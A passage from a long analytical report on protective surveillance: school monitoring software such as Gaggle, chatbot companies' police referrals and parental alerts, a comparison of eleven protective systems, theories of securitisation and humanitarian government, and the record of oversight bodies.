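Companies send the abuse images they remove to NCMEC, which passes them to police, so an image taken off the internet can still help convict someone. No comparable body receives the war videos they remove. Human Rights Watch has called for an independent archive that would keep these videos out of public view but let investigators request them. Platforms could then remove violent propaganda quickly without destroying what may be the only record of a crime.

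## When schools and chatbots watch for self-harm or violence, who is helped?

Thousands of American school districts use software that scans what students write on school computers and accounts, looking for signs that they might hurt themselves or others. Chatbot companies now check their users' conversations for similar signs. Much of this monitoring aims to help the person being monitored, whereas scanning messages for abuse images mainly protects someone other than the sender.

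### How a school alert works

Gaggle, one of the main suppliers, monitors about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 districts, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, a Seattle Times and Associated Press investigation (Bryan and Lurye, 2025). A rival, GoGuardian, had customers in more than 7,000 schools or districts in 2021. NBCC (2025), a counsellors' board, also lists Securly, Lightspeed and ManagedMethods, and warns counsellors to find out how often such tools raise false alarms.

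Gaggle scans what students type or search for on a school laptop at any hour, and on their own devices while they are logged into a school account. It can read emails, documents, web links and calendar entries, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. When a model finds possible signs of bullying, self-harm, suicide or violence, it sends a screenshot to a human reviewer. If the reviewer thinks the material might be serious, Gaggle alerts the school, phoning staff directly if the danger seems imminent. In rare cases when nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the student.

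The quality of the human review is in dispute. UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7* describes an industry that often uses AI with little human oversight. Gaggle says trained safety professionals check each flag, but students suing their school district in Lawrence, Kansas, allege that the company outsources this work to contractors.

Police can also get involved through the school. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee joked in a chat about killing Mexicans after her friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. Gaggle flagged the chat, and police arrested her that morning. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that, according to her family, officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Tennessee had just passed a law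 requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police.

Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the product is meant to catch problems before they reach the police and that the school had misused it. That may well be its purpose, but a Tennessee school that receives an alert about a threat has little freedom to respond with only a quiet talk.

### Alerts, false alarms and leaks

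The best public figures come from the two Associated Press investigations, because suppliers do not publish their error rates. All four districts in this table used Gaggle.

| District | Period | Alerts | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Nearly 2,200 students flagged | About 10% of all students, and 1 in 4 at one arts school |
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues |
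| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 | 281 about suicide, 168 about harassment |
| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases |

In Lawrence, more than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. Gaggle flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also deleted photography students' pictures from their online folders as suspected nudity, and the students had to use their own backups to show the pictures were harmless.

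Still, one in three alerts being serious is a good result when searching for something rare. Roughly 400 alerts in ten months gave Lawrence's staff something to look into. Two false alarms for every real problem could be acceptable if a false alarm leads to a short conversation with a counsellor. One counsellor in Vancouver welcomed false alarms as a chance to meet students she did not know.

Alerts had much more serious consequences in Polk County, where about one in seven led to an involuntary hospitalisation case under Florida's Baker Act. The law lets the authorities force a person who may be dangerous to themselves or others to undergo a mental health evaluation. Intervening in some of these 72 cases may have saved a life. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember the experience as traumatic rather than helpful. Judging whether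 the interventions helped would require knowing how the 72 students were doing a year later.

Even accurate alerts can harm students. In Vancouver, at least six students may have been outed to school staff after writing about their sexuality or gender. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. The board stopped using Gaggle in 2023, although most staff surveyed had found it helpful.

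The monitoring also creates a store of students' most private writing. When reporters asked the Vancouver school district what kind of content Gaggle flagged, it accidentally gave them links to almost 3,500 unredacted documents without password protection. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours, but leaves the links open until then so that staff who receive an alert at night can read it quickly on their phones.

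Parents and students have gone to court over the software or the consequences of its alerts. The Tennessee girl's parents sued the school system, and the Lawrence students argue that Gaggle subjected them to unconstitutional surveillance. The students also say the software blocked an email requesting records, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1213*. Gaggle reportedly denies compromising privacy.

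### Does the software prevent suicides?

School staff often say that monitoring helps students. Officials in Lawrence credit Gaggle with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a Vancouver counsellor called it "good for catching suicide and self-harm". These accounts deserve weight because counsellors who read a student's message and then talk to the student learn things that statistics don't show. But officials also told reporters that they do not measure how well the software works. When a student survives after an alert, the school may have saved a life, or the student may have lived anyway.

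A former superintendent near Seattle described a middle school student, possibly a trafficking victim, who asked for help by typing messages knowing that a staff member would read them. Nobody had planned for the monitoring to be used this way.

No controlled study has shown that the software reduces suicides. As of March 2025, Bryan and Lurye had found no independent research showing a measurable fall in suicide or violence. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. K-12 Dive reports that RAND's researchers considered the tools potentially useful, and that the parents, advocates and school staff they interviewed worried about privacy and the lack of research on accuracy. RAND advised schools to consult their communities and tell students and caregivers about the monitoring.

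A single district is too small to show whether the software prevents suicides. Suppose, for illustration, that one student in 10,000 dies by suicide each year. Vancouver's district has about 22,000 students, so there would be about two deaths a year, and a fall to one could easily be chance. If 3 million students had the software and 3 million did not, a reduction of one-fifth would mean 240 deaths instead of 300, a difference researchers could probably distinguish from chance. States could have run such a trial when demand grew during the pandemic by randomly choosing which districts received the software first.

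The trial should also test spending the money on counsellors instead. Vancouver paid $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, or about $5 per student a year, which is roughly what one extra counsellor would have cost. One counsellor could not read 22,000 students' writing but could sit down with a student, which software cannot do. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND study, pointed out that more alerts will not improve prevention in a school with too few counsellors to respond.

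Monitoring can also make students hide their problems. The Vancouver counsellor said that students find workarounds once they know they are being flagged. A girl in Owasso stopped searching for anything personal on her school computer, including questions about her period. If the students in most danger are also the most careful about what they type, the software will mostly flag students in less danger.

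### Whom does OpenAI tell?

A student can at least expect a school to supervise its own laptops. Many people use chatbots as they might use a diary or a therapist, so monitoring those conversations is more intrusive, and it can also lead to arrest.

*Our commitment to community safety* (2026), by OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, is the fullest published description of how this works. Software looks for possible threats in conversations and behaviour. Trained staff read each flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or pass it to colleagues for a deeper investigation. If those colleagues see an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police, whether or not the user has named a target, a method and a time.

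OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. The chatbot directs people to crisis lines instead. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that, since May 2026, adults have also been able to choose a friend or relative for the company to contact, who must agree in advance. If the software detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may send an alert, and a human reviewer decides whether to send it, ideally within an hour. The alert mentions self-harm but includes none of the conversation.

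This design is the most respectful in this area because people choose to take part, pick who will hear about it and can change their mind. It cannot reach people who never sign up, and those with nobody to name may be among the most isolated.

Teenagers have less choice. OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as their behaviour, and its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* says that anyone who seems to be under 18 is automatically moved to a restricted version. Parents who have linked their account to their child's may receive an alert about acute distress but cannot read the conversations. Since July 2026, they also receive an alert if OpenAI deactivates the child's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). While building the age-prediction system, OpenAI said that it would try to reach a suicidal teenager's parents and would contact the authorities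 if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. The April 2026 policy describes the alerts to parents but does not mention contacting the authorities.

An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can prove their age through an outside company, Persona. OpenAI has not published how often such mistakes happen. Durham's experience suggests that the parental alerts also carry a risk, since even a message with no details may start a conversation that a gay teenager with hostile parents has been trying to avoid.

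### The pressure to tell someone

Families of people who died have pushed OpenAI to do more. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself sued the company. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) also describes a 29-year-old woman who asked ChatGPT to help with her suicide note. ChatGPT did not encourage her, but it did not alert anyone either. A human therapist would have had to report the danger. By August 2026 OpenAI faced several lawsuits over harm to young people, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026).

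Fixing chatbots' answers could remedy some of this harm without exposing users to surveillance by other people. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so it may suggest a crisis line at first but give an answer it should not many messages later. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested the new teen version and found that it failed in five key areas.

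Improving a chatbot's answers would not be enough when a user is planning to kill others. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, shot dead her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students, a teacher's aide and herself at the local secondary school, CKOM reported. About 25 other people were injured.

OpenAI's software had flagged her account eight months earlier. Staff reviewed it and banned her in June 2025 but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that they had seen no "credible and imminent planning". Owen and Hayes (2026) say in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that employees had debated whether to refer the case. OpenAI contacted the police only after the shootings, and then discovered that she had opened a second account.

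O'Leary wrote in the letter of 26 February that OpenAI had revised its referral criteria "several months ago", and that the account would qualify under the new ones. The revision therefore probably came before the attack. If OpenAI had applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned, it might have reported this one in time for the police to act.

Nobody can say whether a report would have prevented the shootings. The police would have had months to look into her, but the outcome would have depended on what they found and what the law allowed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

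British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). In December the company asked federal courts to dismiss the lawsuits over the shooting, arguing that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). It also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those numbers count against the claim that ChatGPT encouraged her. They also suggest that OpenAI's systems had many warning signs, although a chatbot can refuse a prompt for reasons unrelated to a planned attack.

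OpenAI has been slow to let outsiders examine its records. British Columbia's attorney general said the company refused to hand over the shooter's chat history, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, as The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports. A company should not hand over users' conversations too easily, but here the secrecy also protects OpenAI. A federal judge has refused to keep the conversations sealed and allowed only narrow redactions.

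### What the police referrals have led to

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and says these referrals are disrupting violent plots. The company has hundreds of millions of users, so this is about one referral per million users or fewer. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say where the referrals went, how many led to arrests or how the total compares with earlier quarters.

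A case from March 2026 is a good argument for referrals. A 25-year-old man in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend, noted the places she went and described waiting for her in a car park with a gun. OpenAI told the FBI, and local police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). His lawyer said he owned no guns, so he may never have carried out the plan, but few people would have wanted OpenAI to wait and see whether he did.

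A Brazilian case is less clear. After a report from OpenAI, police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators could not tell whether he had raised an idea himself or was answering a suggestion. OpenAI cites the case as a referral that made a difference.

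Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also reports users. A Florida woman faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), Markus Brinsa, a consultant who writes about chatbot failures, counted two referrals in six weeks and found no published threshold for either. One referral concerned a threat against Anthropic's chief executive.

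The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) cites police records showing that Anthropic filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its staff and offices. Five of the threats appeared in conversations with Claude, and Anthropic gave police the users' identifying information even when its security staff doubted that the threats were credible. Employers have a duty to protect their staff, and threats against AI executives can be real. But a company that both reads the conversation and is the target of the threat is badly placed to judge how serious it is, so a published rule for when to report users is more important.

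### Reasons not to call the police

The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge push companies to report more people to the police. Reporting someone who is suicidal could bring an armed officer to their door, and the visit could frighten them or turn violent. OpenAI's policy of not reporting adult self-harm cases to the police avoids that risk, but it means nobody may come when someone urgently needs help.

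Fear of a report may also stop people from talking. When OpenAI disclosed its referral policy in 2025, a public defender, Stephen Hardwick, said it could be a problem for criminal defence lawyers, who often write about crimes, Futurism reported. Altman had earlier argued that conversations with ChatGPT should have the same kind of privacy as those with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. A person with violent thoughts who would have taken ChatGPT's advice to seek help might now say nothing. Nobody knows how often this happens, because people who stay silent leave no record.

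Governments can use stored conversations for other purposes. Officials asked OpenAI for the content of users' data 75 times in the second half of 2025, and OpenAI disclosed data in 62 of those cases, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. They made 146 such requests in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. Many of these requests probably came from legitimate criminal investigations. But the longer a company keeps conversations to spot patterns of risk, the more conversations officials can request.

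More referrals also require more people to read them carefully, and OpenAI may not have enough. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

### What companies would have to publish

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, with "relevant data" that it will choose itself. To let outsiders judge whether the monitoring helps, it and its competitors would need to publish at least:

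- how many conversations the software flagged, how many a person read and how long that took;
- how many users they reported, in which countries, and whether the concern was a named victim, a wider plot or a threat to the company;
- what the police did next, including visits that found no danger, injuries during visits, charges and convictions;
- how many alerts went to parents and trusted contacts, and how many recipients later said the alert had helped or done harm;
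- how many users who went on to attack someone had never been flagged, or had been flagged and not reported.

The police hold much of the third item, so companies would have to ask them for feedback on each referral. Schools could publish similar figures now, since they already know what happened after each alert.

The messages OpenAI has flagged would also allow a better test. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Solomon later said that OpenAI would do so, but the company did not confirm this to BetaKit, according to *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

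Such a review would find people who meet today's criteria but whom OpenAI did not report at the time. Independent researchers could check, under strict confidentiality, how many of them went on to hurt someone. If the review found 1,000 such people and only one, the Tumbler Ridge shooter, had hurt someone, the new rule would report about 999 other people to police for each attack it had a chance of stopping. If 100 of them had seriously hurt someone, the case for reporting would be far stronger.

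## What do protective justifications leave out?

The people who run protective systems usually say clearly whom the system is for. They say less about who else it affects, and few of them check whether it protects anyone. Eleven of the cases compare as follows:

| Case | Claimed beneficiary | Who was watched or harmed | Second uses | Did anyone measure the benefit? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
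| Chicago risk list | People at risk of being shot | People police had arrested | Tougher prosecution, gang operations | Yes, for the first version | No clear protection; few offers of help |
| Pasco County visits | The community | Listed people and their families | None documented | No | Sheriff admitted repeated constitutional violations |
| British homicide prediction | The public | Convicted people | Police records reused for research | Only its accuracy | Never a working system |
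| VioGén | Women attacked or threatened by partners | The men; women rated too low | None found | Accuracy, but not protection | Compulsory protection by risk level; effect unknown |
| Frontex flights | People on boats | The same people, if Libyan forces catch them | Border control | No; outsiders found only correlations | Some boats helped; thousands of people returned to Libya |
| ICE tracking | Migrants spared detention | Mostly people ICE would have released anyway | Finding people to detain, according to a lawyer | No comparison group | Mostly net-widening |
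| Rohingya registration | Refugees needing aid | The same refugees | Data passed to Myanmar | No evidence found | Access to aid; about 42,000 people reportedly cleared for return |
| AI targeting | Civilians near targets | The same civilians | None documented | No | Faster strikes; effect on civilian deaths unknown |
| Message scanning | Abused children | Users, including teenagers | Feared, not shown | Partly; a few countries count children | Many images and suspects found; number of children protected unknown |
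| School monitoring | Students in distress | Students | Arrests | No controlled study | Some timely help, many false alarms |
| ChatGPT police referrals | Possible victims | Users | Government requests for stored chats | No | Over 200 referrals in three months; few known outcomes |

These cases are a biased sample. Many became known because something went wrong or campaigners objected, and a system that worked without incident would have attracted fewer investigators. The cases can show which facts officials and companies tend to leave out, and who managed to include them, but not how often protective claims fail.

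### Second uses and errors

In seven of the eleven cases, someone used the system or its data for a purpose beyond the stated goal of protection. Sometimes this other purpose was public, as with Frontex, which has never hidden that its planes also guard a border. In Chicago, however, several commanders did not know that the scores were used for anything beyond offering help.

A law can also add a second use to a system. Eurodac, an EU database, has long held the fingerprints of asylum seekers. The EU's new migration pact also requires images of their faces, including the faces of children as young as six, according to EDRi's *When technology is the problem, not the solution* (2025).

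VioGén is the clearest exception. Judges and prosecutors see a woman's first risk assessment, but the rules say so openly, and they use it to decide how to protect her. Matching known abuse images may be another exception, because the concern that governments will add other images to the lists is still hypothetical.

Errors often harm someone other than the person the system is supposed to help. A father lost his account when Google's classifier flagged a photograph meant for a nurse. But when VioGén underestimates a woman's risk, she bears the consequences herself, as do civilians when a military database has no record of their school.

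Some operators are fairly open about errors. Google's EU figures include both rejected flags and restored accounts, and Spain has publicly chosen which kind of error it would rather make. But the companies that sell school monitoring publish no error rates, so a school board cannot know in advance how many students it will alarm needlessly.

### The alternative nobody paid for

Officials tend to compare a protective system with doing nothing, although the same money or effort could have gone elsewhere. Vancouver's school district could have paid for a counsellor, and Chicago's police could have offered help to many more of the people on their list. The Pentagon had already funded an alternative, its civilian-harm staff, but cut most of that staff while speeding up its targeting.

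An untried alternative isn't necessarily better than the system in use. The obvious alternative to VioGén is police officers' own judgment, which did badly in England and Wales. Leaving out an alternative matters most when it is cheap and easy to test, such as reminding migrants of their court dates instead of tracking them.

Protective justifications most consistently leave out a comparison with what would have happened without the system. Of the eleven cases, only Chicago's first list had an evaluation that compared the people it was meant to protect with similar people who were not on it. The fall in European abuse reports in 2020 could have served as a second test, but nobody could say how many children the fall affected.

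The gap limits critics as well as officials, since without a comparison nobody can say that a system has saved no one.

### Consent and names

By definition, people cannot refuse a coercive system, so citing their lack of consent as a finding about these cases would be circular. Cases where officials claim to offer a choice are more revealing. Rohingya refugees received receipts for their consent in a language few of them could read, and only companies can choose whether to take part in Europe's "voluntary" scanning.

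A few protective systems give people a real choice. Adults can decide whether ChatGPT may alert a friend, and some women in Spain can decline police protection. These choices don't make either system entirely voluntary, but they show that a system meant to protect people can still let them refuse.

Names can hide what a system does. ICE's "Alternatives to Detention" program is mostly not an alternative to detention. Britain's Homicide Prediction Project was later renamed "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment", which would mean little to a person whose records were in it. An EU naval mission recorded even interceptions by militias as "rescues".

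A new name can also be more accurate, as when Spain stopped rating some women's risk as "not appreciated". Pasco's sheriff did not rely on a caring name. A fair test is whether the new name gives the people affected a better or worse idea of what may happen to them.

### Calling something a threat

One explanation for why such incomplete claims persuade people comes from securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in their 1998 book *Security*. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they asked how a military, environmental, economic, societal or political issue becomes a security issue. Earlier scholars of security had mostly asked which dangers were real and how states should respond.

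In securitisation theory, someone with authority claims that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable, such as a nation. If the audience accepts the claim, leaders can take measures that would not have been possible in normal politics. Making the claim is itself an action, as making a promise is. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* gives the example of calling a migrant camp in Calais "the Jungle", which portrays it as lawless and invites a different response than a plain description would.

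There is some experimental support for the idea that citing protection makes people more willing to accept surveillance. Siegel (2013), in *Will You Accept the Government's Friend Request?*, asked 883 registered American voters whether they agreed with the government monitoring internet use. Half of them, chosen at random, read that this was "in an effort to prevent terrorism". Those words raised average support by more than three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. People who never used social networks still leaned slightly against monitoring after reading them, so the words mainly softened opposition. The effect almost vanished among the heaviest users of social networks, but only 41 people reported using them for an hour or more a day, and the survey dates from 2008.

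Ziller and Helbling (2021), in *Public Support for State Surveillance*, ran survey experiments in four European countries and found that people were ready to approve far-reaching surveillance, including face recognition. They argue that support depends on how necessary, extensive and reliable the measures are. The public may be more open to evidence than officials assume.

Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka point out in *‘Securitization’ revisited* that the founders of securitisation theory gave only vague criteria for deciding when an audience has accepted a threat. One scholar suggested treating a change in policy as evidence of acceptance, but this is circular if the theory uses acceptance to explain the policy. The review also describes how Tony Blair took Britain into the Iraq war in 2003 with a vote in Parliament but without the public's support. A leader may therefore need to persuade only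 those with the formal power to approve a decision.

The theory fits some of these cases better than others. A Frontex official who speaks of threats coming to Europe's borders fits it closely. Europe's scanning exemption suspends ordinary privacy law, but members of the European Parliament have bargained over it for years, which is normal politics. American school districts buy monitoring software much as they buy other software, and nobody has to declare an emergency. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) finds a similar limit in AI policy, where the theory explains well why AI became a security issue but explains little of what institutions then do.

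The language of protection also shapes arguments over whether to regulate AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American officials and AI companies have turned choices with several legitimate options into "binary questions of national survival".

### Calling someone a victim

Most of the claims in these cases are about someone who needs help, and the anthropologist Didier Fassin explains these claims better. In *Humanitarian Reason*, Fassin (2012) defines "humanitarian government" as "the deployment of moral sentiments in contemporary politics". Officials who govern this way justify their actions by pointing to suffering. People who receive compassion are expected to be grateful for help that people with rights could demand.

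In *Compassion and Repression*, Fassin (2005) tells the story of Marie, a 25-year-old from Haiti. Unknown attackers had murdered her father, a dissident, and a group of men had raped her. France rejected her asylum claim and her appeal for lack of evidence. After doctors found that she had HIV, France let her stay for "humanitarian reasons", which made her residence a favour rather than a right.

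Her case was part of a wider change. France accepted 80% of asylum seekers as refugees in 1981 but rejected 80% in 1999. The number of residence permits issued each year for illness rose sevenfold during the 1990s, and by 2000 it matched the number of new refugees. An interior ministry official told Fassin that in one round of legalisations, humanitarian cases had been a priority and political asylum "a subsidiary concern". In *Where ethics and politics meet*, Ticktin (2006) also found that illness had become a main route to legal residence for undocumented immigrants in France.

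This is good evidence that the two trends occurred together, but weaker evidence that compassion caused asylum to decline. Fassin also describes growing hostility to immigrants and orders to officials to accept fewer claims, which could have reduced asylum without any new route for the sick. Compassion also led France to create a right in 1998, when it made serious illness a legal ground for a residence permit. Without that right, Marie would probably have had no legal way to stay.

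Another of Fassin's cases shows the discretion more clearly. In February 2001 a ship called the East Sea ran aground on the French Riviera with about 900 people aboard, most of them Kurds. Politicians first called them illegal immigrants, and the authorities confined them. Television then showed crying children behind barbed wire, and the prime minister promised to use "humanitarian criteria". France later recognised 83% of those who applied as refugees, when it was accepting only 12% of all applicants. The Kurds may have had unusually strong claims, but the television pictures very likely made a difference.

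Several of the cases involve this kind of discretion. Chicago's commanders could decide whether to offer anyone help, and ICE officers choose who wears an ankle tag. But under VioGén each risk level brings compulsory measures, so the police owe patrols to a woman at medium risk whether or not she seems especially deserving.

Miriam Ticktin, also an anthropologist, adds two problems in Public Seminar's *the problem with humanitarian borders* (2015). The first is that people must seem innocent to be pitied. When officials divide people into innocent victims and guilty smugglers, a migrant who helps relatives cross is a bit of both and doesn't fit well in either group. German teenagers who share nude pictures of themselves face the same problem, because the law that protects them can also make them suspects.

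The other problem is that calling something an emergency makes it seem to have no history. American politicians treated the arrival of unaccompanied children in 2014 as a sudden crisis, but the number arriving had already risen from 13,000 in 2012 to more than 25,000 in 2013. Emergency measures can also last a long time, as Europe's "temporary" scanning exemption has.

Ticktin goes too far in writing that there is no legal obligation to rescue, because the law of the sea requires captains to help people in distress. In the Mediterranean, the difficulty is often that officials decide who counts as in distress, so the right to rescue still depends on their discretion.

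Appearing to care may also make surveillance more acceptable. Degli Esposti, Ball and Dibb (2021), in *What's in it for us?*, studied attitudes in nine EU countries to smart cameras, phone tracking and the inspection of internet traffic. People were more accepting of all three if they believed that security agencies were benevolent. For phone tracking and traffic inspection, which seemed riskier, acceptance was also linked to beliefs about the agencies' competence and integrity. These are correlations, and people who already like a technology may think better of whoever uses it. But they suggest that an agency could win support for surveillance that seems less risky by appearing benevolent, without showing that the surveillance works.

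### Aid and border controls

Aid agencies have a stronger claim to benevolence than most security agencies, but their data collection can also put people at risk. In a 2019 article that Almendron reposted, Data & Society researcher Mark Latonero used the term "surveillance humanitarianism" for large data collection systems that "inadvertently increase the vulnerability of people in urgent need".

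His main example was Yemen. The UN's World Food Programme suspected that food was going to the Houthi rebels who controlled the capital, and wanted to check recipients' irises and fingerprints. The Houthis refused, called the checks an intelligence operation and demanded access to the data. The agency's registration system, SCOPE, handles aid for more than 50 million people worldwide, according to PRIO's *Humanitarian Biometrics in Yemen*, so his argument applies well beyond Yemen.

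Latonero questioned whether catching a few thieves required tracking everyone who was hungry. He cited a report commissioned by Oxfam that found little evidence that biometrics reduce fraud at key points in food distribution. He also wanted people to be able to opt out without losing their food, an option that would have helped the Rohingya as well.

In *Contesting border artificial intelligence*, La Fors and Meissner (2022) argued that the draft of the EU's AI Act would favour the safety of a border system over the safety of migrants. The draft borrowed from product safety law, which protects consumers, but the customer for a border system is a government, not the migrant it scans. A face recognition system could therefore work as its buyer expects and still help send someone back to danger.

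They also describe a cycle in which wrong matches lead authorities to collect more biometric data in the hope of greater certainty. Accuracy matters a lot to people whom the system wrongly matches, so it is worth improving, but greater accuracy does not help people whom officials treat unfairly after a correct match. The criticism concerns the draft, which lawmakers later changed, but the question of whom a rule is meant to keep safe applies to any safety rule.

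### Objections to judging a policy by its framing

A bad motive doesn't make a policy wrong. If ICE had adopted tracking only to please a contractor, a man released from a cell with a tracking tag would still be better off. This objection defeats any argument that infers harm from motive. Fassin largely accepts it, since he criticizes the unequal relationship between those who give help and those who need it, whatever the giver intends.

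Critics can also make their charge impossible to refute. Popper (1957) made this complaint about the theories of the psychologists Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler, which could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life trying to save one. If a theory fits every possible act, another example that fits it confirms very little.

A critic can likewise say that Frontex doesn't care about drowning migrants if it issues few mayday calls, and that it is polishing its image if it issues many. EDRi comes close to this reasoning when it warns that talk of efficiency may hide surveillance's "true function: social control of those at the margins". If critics treat every benefit as a cover for control, no evidence of benefit can count against their charge. *Critique and Critical Making* (2020) reports that the literary scholar Rita Felski has a similar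 worry about reading everything for hidden guilt, and that she calls critique "finite, limited, and fallible".

This objection defeats some critics, but not the complaint about omissions, because each omission can be checked. VioGén does well on several of them.

The hardest objection for critics to answer is that refusing a system also harms people. In Yemen, the World Food Programme partly suspended food aid when it could not get the biometric checks it wanted. Devex's *Biometrics disagreement leads to food aid suspension in Yemen* quotes Elizabeth Dickinson of the International Crisis Group as saying civilians had been "on the losing end" both before and after that decision. Latonero himself concedes that hunger may outweigh privacy at that moment, though leaked data could get people killed later.

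People who want to stop a system should therefore have to say what would happen without it, just as its makers should. But that doesn't mean accepting whatever system is offered. Medical workers in Greece treated Syrian refugees without collecting any personal data because they feared the Syrian military would hack their records. A food agency that has to ration supplies could not do exactly the same, and a less intrusive check might not have satisfied the Houthis. Still, other options were conceivable besides collecting everyone's irises or letting people starve.

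Critics also bring their own assumptions. La Fors and Meissner start from the premise that migration is not a societal problem, and Ticktin wants to replace the language of compassion with the language of justice, which some movements take to mean open borders. Many voters would reject both starting points. They could still agree that product safety rules overlook migrants, because that argument doesn't depend on how many migrants a country should admit.

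Critics' language does deserve the same scrutiny as officials'. A campaigner who calls a tracking app a "digital shackle" still has to find out whether the person using it would otherwise be in a cell. But this objection does not justify a policy that the evidence doesn't support.

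## What have oversight bodies done?

Inspectors, regulators and judges can often demand records that journalists and campaigners never see, so they are well placed to find out whether a system protects anyone. They have ended some systems and penalised the operators of others. But most have asked whether the operator followed proper procedures, and very few have checked whether the system made people safer.

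### Bodies that can only advise

Chicago's Inspector General and the European Ombudsman both uncovered facts that officials had not published, but neither could order a police force or a border agency to change. The Chicago report also came out after the police had dropped the risk scores.

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a small agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Its powers are equally limited, but it can read classified files, and it once tested a claim that surveillance protected people. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a government contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. Officials said this helped to stop terrorist attacks. The board examined the cases they cited and reported in January 2014 that it had found none in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation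 into a threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

That programme did not depend on AI, but overseers could check a chatbot's referrals to police or alerts from a school laptop in the same way, by examining each claimed success. Later in 2014 the board judged another programme, which collects foreigners' messages through American companies, to be valuable, so it was not hostile to surveillance in general.

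In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That left one member, too few to open a new investigation or issue a formal report. A federal judge ruled that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling.

The president also dismissed about 17 inspectors general that month, including the Pentagon's. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security cut nearly all the staff of three offices that handled complaints about civil rights, detention and immigration services. That left fewer people to hear migrants' complaints about ICE's ankle tags. The department said the offices had obstructed immigration enforcement with bureaucratic hurdles. After civil rights groups sued, it said the offices would continue to do the work the law requires.

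The administration argues that an elected president should control the officials who exercise executive power. This argument is serious when applied to agencies that make policy, but weak when applied to a board that can only write reports. The auditors who found the gaps in ICE's attendance records work for Congress, which gives them some protection from the president.

### Regulators that can fine or give orders

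The Greek Ministry of Migration and Asylum uses two surveillance systems in its camps for asylum seekers on the Aegean islands. Centaur combines cameras and drones with software that analyses how people move. Hyperion controls the gates, where residents present a card and a fingerprint. The ministry described Centaur as a way to manage security in and around the camps.

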